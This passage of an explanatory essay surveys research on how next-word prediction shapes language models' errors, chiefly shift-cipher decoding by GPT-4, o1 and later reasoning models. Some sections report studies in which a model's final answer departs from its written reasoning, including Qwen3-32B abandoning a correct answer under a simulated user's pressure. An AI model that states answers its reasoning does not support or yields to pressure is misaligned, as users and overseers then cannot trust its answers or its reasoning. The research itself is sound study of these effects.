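GPT-4 therefore needed to write out the letters. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) describes a chain of thought as external memory that can hold any running value the model can name and find again, such as a decoded letter. When Dai and Fan asked models to count long rows of identical items, where a note made partway can't be tied to a particular item, turning reasoning on produced no median gain across 77 pairs of configurations.

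The asterisk result does not hold for every later model. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

The worked example in the prompt mattered much less than the steps GPT-4 wrote out. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the decoded letters in the example with random ones, or described rot-13 but demonstrated rot-14, GPT-4 did about as well as before. It apparently took the format from the example and filled in the content from what it already knew. However, the flawed prompts printed in the paper are all for rot-13, the shift for which GPT-4 least needed a good example.

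Flawed examples can be harmless in training as well. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning chains swapped between unrelated mathematics problems never wrote a valid chain, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training. Swapping the chain when a model answers, however, can lower accuracy. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave five open models their own reasoning on multiple-choice questions, and accuracy rose by 18 to 33 percentage points over answering with no reasoning. With reasoning from a different question, the change ranged from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 3.

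### Do answers follow the reasoning in other models?

Prabhakar and colleagues studied only one task, using models that newer ones have long since replaced. They chose ciphers because they could vary difficulty, frequency and answer probability separately, which is seldom possible with other tasks. But the mixture of processes they found may not carry over to those tasks.

The closest study to a replication is Musawi and Lu (2025). *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, which wrote out its letter mappings unprompted when decoding. At shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of texts made of English words, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of texts made of nonsense words. Musawi and Lu think GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of English words. That is plausible for a shift of 3, where the gap was widest. But gaps of 40 and 36 points remained at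 shifts of 6 and 9, which are rarely used to encode text, and a bias towards probable answers explains those gaps more easily. Each figure comes from only 25 texts.

In another test, Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table matching each letter to its coded form before giving its answer. The tables were correct, but GPT-4o got only 10% of the English texts right at a shift of 6 and 2% at a shift of 9, counting encoding and decoding together. It failed to apply a solution it had already written out, which is the same puzzle the number prompt raised with an older model.

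Other researchers have looked for the same mismatch in reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, tested the idea of two paths directly. They inserted a misleading hint into a model's reasoning, fine-tuned the model to memorise a wrong answer, or did both. Either change could alter the final answer, and the two together had more effect when they favoured the same wrong answer. Both changes had less effect on larger models, and less in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

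Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, rewrote the conclusion at the end of a model's chain of reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. QwQ-32B followed the new conclusion only about 20% of the time on hard science questions and 13% on factual ones. Another model of the same size followed it 41% and 82% of the time. A low rate is not necessarily a fault, because the planted conclusion contradicts the reasoning before it and a careful reader would ignore it too.

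Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, avoided that difficulty by not altering the chains. They had a simulated user repeatedly challenge correct answers without offering new evidence. When the model Qwen3-32B first gave in on a multiple-choice question, its chain still reached the right answer about half the time. This resembles GPT-4 writing STAY after spelling out STAZ, except that the error came from user pressure rather than word frequency. The chain still seems to have helped, since Qwen3-32B gave in more than twice as often with its reasoning mode off.

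A chain can also match the answer without having produced it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before the chain ends, and further steps then leave its probability unchanged. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that this happens especially early on easy recall questions. On difficult science questions, the models' internal states suggested they were still working towards an answer as they wrote.

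One experiment connects the mismatch to next-word prediction. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks from scratch to predict the next token in short arithmetic problems, each with one intermediate step and a solution. They randomly corrupted some of the intermediate steps in the training data, then tested whether changing the step a network had written would change its solution. When few training examples had corrupted steps, the networks relied on the written step. Above a certain level of corruption, they learned to compute the solution directly from the original problem. These networks are much smaller and simpler than GPT-4, and their problems have only one intermediate step, but they show that training on next-token prediction alone can produce a model that writes out a step without using it to reach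 the solution.

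## The third case: o1 and the reasoning models after it

The models in the first two cases had learned mainly by predicting text. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had also trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. o1 learned to write a long chain of thought before each answer. If embers of autoregression come from training on next-word prediction, a model also trained on another objective might lose them.

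McCoy and colleagues tested o1 in October 2024. They thought it might still show some effects of next-word prediction, because OpenAI had probably trained it heavily on that task too, although OpenAI's documentation did not say so. Shunyu Yao, one of the five researchers, worked at OpenAI by then, and they note that he took no part in the paper's speculation about how o1 works. Because o1 queries were expensive, they used only some of the original tasks.

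### Probable and improbable answers

o1 was more accurate when the correct answer was more probable in all four tasks tested for this effect: decoding shift ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. GPT-4 had scored 13% and 51% on rot-13 in the first study. o1 did far better on both kinds of answer, but the gap between them was no smaller.

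OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from users but reported how many tokens each one contained. McCoy and colleagues used the number of these "thinking tokens" as a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more of them when the answer was improbable. The improbable sentences were no longer than the probable ones, so the extra tokens did not come from copying out longer text.

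### Common and rare tasks

At first, task frequency seemed not to affect o1's scores. McCoy and colleagues gave o1 a common and a rare version of each of five tasks, such as rot-13 and rot-12, or alphabetical and reverse alphabetical sorting. It scored about the same on both versions of every task, whereas the older models had done much worse on at least some of the rare versions.

But o1 did so well on these tasks that a ceiling effect might have hidden a real difference in difficulty. To check, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting task, the first letter of each word usually determined its position. They replaced the words with ones that all began with "i", so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters too. It was substantially better at sorting these lists into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they used less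 probable messages, which they already knew were harder for o1. It decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the messages were highly probable, but did better on rot-13 when they were of medium or low probability.

McCoy and colleagues chose the harder tests after the first ones had shown no difference, which is usually a reason for caution. Here the follow-up was fair, because it could have shown that the ceiling explanation was wrong. If task frequency had no effect on o1, the harder tests should have lowered its scores equally on the common and rare versions of a task.

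The number of thinking tokens o1 used showed a difference that its accuracy did not. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters. It also used far more for rot-12 than for rot-13. For Pig Latin, linear functions and the original sorting task, it used almost the same number for both versions. Overall, three of the five tasks showed some sign of an effect, while Pig Latin and linear functions showed none in either accuracy or token use.

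Some of these differences may have other causes. Finding the second letter of a word is arguably more work than finding the first, regardless of a model's training data. Rot-13 is also inherently slightly easier than rot-12, because moving a letter 13 places forward or back gives the same result. A model therefore can't decode rot-13 in the wrong direction, an error GPT-4 had made on other shifts. A model that checked the direction would use more tokens on rot-12 even if it had seen both ciphers equally often.

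### What thinking tokens measure

The case for counting tokens assumes that models write more when a problem is harder, and later studies broadly support this. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose questions combine several kinds of thinking, found that the average number of tokens grew roughly exponentially with a question's difficulty in essentially every model. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared models with people on dilemmas about moderating online content, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on problems of finding the best explanation. The second study removed the effect of question length, since people take longer over longer questions. The open model GPT-OSS-120B still used more tokens on the questions that took people longer.

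Token counts are much less useful for comparing one model with another. In *OckBench* (2025), a small Qwen model averaged 116,000 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger one averaged 26,000 and got 67.5% right. Even for a single model, the counts varied widely on problems it rarely solved. McCoy and colleagues compared o1 only with itself, which avoided the problem of comparing different models.

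A long reasoning chain is also a poor guide to whether the answer will be wrong. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that when GPT-OSS-20B worked on competition mathematics, the length of its reasoning tracked a problem's difficulty for people more closely than the model's own chance of solving it. The acronym result fits this, since o1 needed many more tokens for the rare version of the task, with second letters, but still made almost no mistakes.

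### Two possible causes

McCoy and colleagues suggested two ways o1 could have kept its sensitivity to probability. One is that o1 still generates text token by token, and any system trained on statistical prediction should lean towards probable text. GPT-4 had done this when it decoded letters correctly but then combined them into the wrong word. The other is that a reasoning model may consider several lines of thought and prefer the one that leads to a more plausible answer. Reinforcement learning could then add a further bias towards plausible answers, because plausibility is often a good reason to prefer an answer.

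They could not tell these causes apart while o1's chains were hidden. Developers of some later models let users read the chains, and Musawi and Lu saw something like the second cause in two of them. When they asked QwQ-32B to decode nonsense words, its chains frequently expressed doubt about the decoding because the result looked wrong, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. It got none right at shifts of 3, 6 or 9. DeepSeek-R1's chains also repeatedly included the objection that the output made no sense in English, but the model eventually gave the right answer.

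The DeepSeek-R1 result comes from a single query, because the company's server was unstable. Still, it offers a simple explanation of why o1 uses extra tokens on improbable messages. A model may find the right letters quickly and then spend a long time checking them because they don't spell anything.

Copying also remained a problem. Musawi and Lu asked DeepSeek-R1 five times to encode two nonsense words with a shift of 3. The model worked out the correct letters in its chain of thought but got the final answer wrong every time, usually by swapping two neighbouring letters.

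McCoy and colleagues were unsure what would remove the bias completely. They suggested adding components that make no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python code. Code would shift the letters exactly, but a model that favors probable text could still reject the correct output if it looked like nonsense.

### Later reasoning models on ciphers

Shift ciphers soon became much easier for reasoning models. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested prompting methods on the seven-letter strings from the earlier GPT-4 study, with 25 strings for each of the 25 shifts. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o averaged 79.5% across all shifts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 80.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 93.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 98.4% at its highest.

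o3-mini's average of 98.4% means ten errors in 625 strings. Even if all ten had fallen on one shift, it would have decoded 60% of the strings at that shift. When GPT-4 answered directly in the first study, it decoded fewer than 3% of ordinary sentences at each of 22 shifts. The tasks differ in length and prompting, but o3-mini clearly did not show the same near-total failure on rare shifts.

The prompt still mattered a great deal. Another method, which asked for a general strategy before the reasoning, cut the score of o3-mini at its highest setting to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to answers in the wrong format, so the low score is weak evidence about the model's ability to decode. They also tested only the most probable strings, on which o1 had already done equally well with rot-13 and rot-12, so we can't tell from their results whether improbable answers remained harder for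 o3-mini.

Two benchmarks from 2025 instead compare a well-known shift cipher with Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that "a" becomes "z" and "b" becomes "y". Atbash is as simple as a shift cipher but presumably rarer online. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) uses a shift of 3, and *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses rot-13. The table shows the percentage of messages that each model decoded exactly. The reasoning models in it are o4-mini, o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

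| Benchmark | Model | Shift cipher | Atbash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskey and colleagues (shift of 3) | GPT-4o | 90% | 17% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 90% |
| | o4-mini | 90% | 88% |
| Li and colleagues (rot-13) | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 38% | 3% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% |
| | o1 | 60% | 79% |
| | o1-mini | 46% | 68% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 59% |

GPT-4o shows the old pattern very strongly. Maskey and colleagues found that messages in the two ciphers average almost the same number of tokens, about 238 and 234, so token counts don't explain the pattern. The gap between the ciphers nearly disappears for o4-mini. Maskey and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to new letter substitutions, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, did at least as well on both ciphers.

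The o1 result is harder to explain by task frequency. o1 scored 19 points higher on the rarer cipher, and with 262 messages per cipher, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. There was no ceiling effect either, since o1 scored only 60% on rot-13. One possible reason for the result is that Li and colleagues did not name the cipher. Models had to infer the rule from three examples, so some errors may have come from misidentifying the cipher rather than misapplying it. Even so, task frequency does not predict the order of the two ciphers for every reasoning model, since o1-mini shows the same reversal as o1, while DeepSeek-R1 shows the predicted order.

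### Measuring a prior directly

All these experiments infer a model's prior from its mistakes. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimated one from questions with no right answer. They gave models random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. A random string contains no hidden message, so every shift is equally plausible and any consistent preference must come from the model.

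For each string, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the 26 answers and converted these into log odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by that of a reference answer. They then assumed that:

observed log odds = prior log odds + evidence in the string + noise

With random strings, the evidence term is zero, so the estimated prior is essentially the average of the observed log odds, shifted slightly towards a uniform distribution to reduce the effect of noise.

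Cheng and colleagues tested three small models, and none spread its probability evenly across the shifts. Google's two Gemma 3 models favoured a few small shifts, and the larger, with four billion parameters, strongly favoured one. Cheng and colleagues suggest this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

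This supports the idea that models have preferences among ciphers before they see any evidence. It supports more weakly the idea that those preferences come from how often each cipher appears online, because small numbers are common in all kinds of text and a model that simply favoured them would produce a similar result. The three models also differ from one another, although their developers all used web text. None of them is a reasoning model like o1, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning training changes these preferences or only helps a model overcome them.

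### The frontier models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original tests on the leading models of 2026. Researchers have continued to say, in the present tense and without newer figures, that language models do better on probable answers. When Ku and colleagues said so in March 2025, their example was still GPT-4 decoding a cipher.

Rerunning the cipher and sorting tasks unchanged might reveal little, because models now get perfect or near-perfect scores on many simple tasks. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on six models. Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models answered all 500 questions correctly in both conditions, and the study lists them as untestable instead of reporting that reasoning had no effect. A useful rerun would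 need to include harder items, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1, and record thinking tokens.

The higher scores weaken the practical warning in the first study that people should be careful about using language models in low-probability situations. A rare shift alone is no longer a good reason to expect a wrong answer from a reasoning model such as o3-mini.

The claim about relative difficulty compares two versions of a task that differ only in probability, so high average scores do not test it. A model could get nearly every answer right and still need more tokens, or make slightly more errors, when the correct answer is improbable text.

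### Does later training make the theory out of date?

Kelsey Piper objects in The Argument that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors, citing how developers train them and what they can now do. To show what pure text prediction looks like, she asked GPT-2, a small model from before the chatbot era, who was president in 1880. It continued her words as if they came from the middle of a history book and made up the details. Modern assistants answer the question because of instruction tuning and further reinforcement learning, and Piper thinks almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from this later training. One reader replied that nearly all of a model's information still comes from the initial training on text prediction.

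GPT-2 is also far smaller than a modern model, so Piper's comparison mixes two differences, as she partly acknowledges. But she is right that the first phase of training alone does not explain how an assistant behaves. She also points out that a current model can write deliberately surprising sentences on request, which would be strange if it could only produce the most likely next word. This is a good reply to people who believe models can do nothing else, but it is less of a problem for McCoy and colleagues, who said only that improbable answers are harder. Thousands of different sentences would satisfy a request for a surprising one, while a cipher has one right answer, and every letter must be correct.

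The first study had already tested models that had been through much of the training Piper describes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were chat assistants that followed instructions, and they still turned "otters" into "others". Training for o1 added reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning, but answer probability still affected its accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues argue that every kind of optimisation shapes a model's behaviour. On this view, o1 was good at the tasks because OpenAI had trained it to reason, and it remained sensitive to probability because it had also learned to predict text. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any mixture of improvement and remaining bias would fit unless the theory also predicts how much each kind of training matters. A more specific prediction would be that the bias shrinks most on tasks resembling those used in reinforcement learning.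 Testing that on o1 would require a list of its training problems, which OpenAI did not publish.
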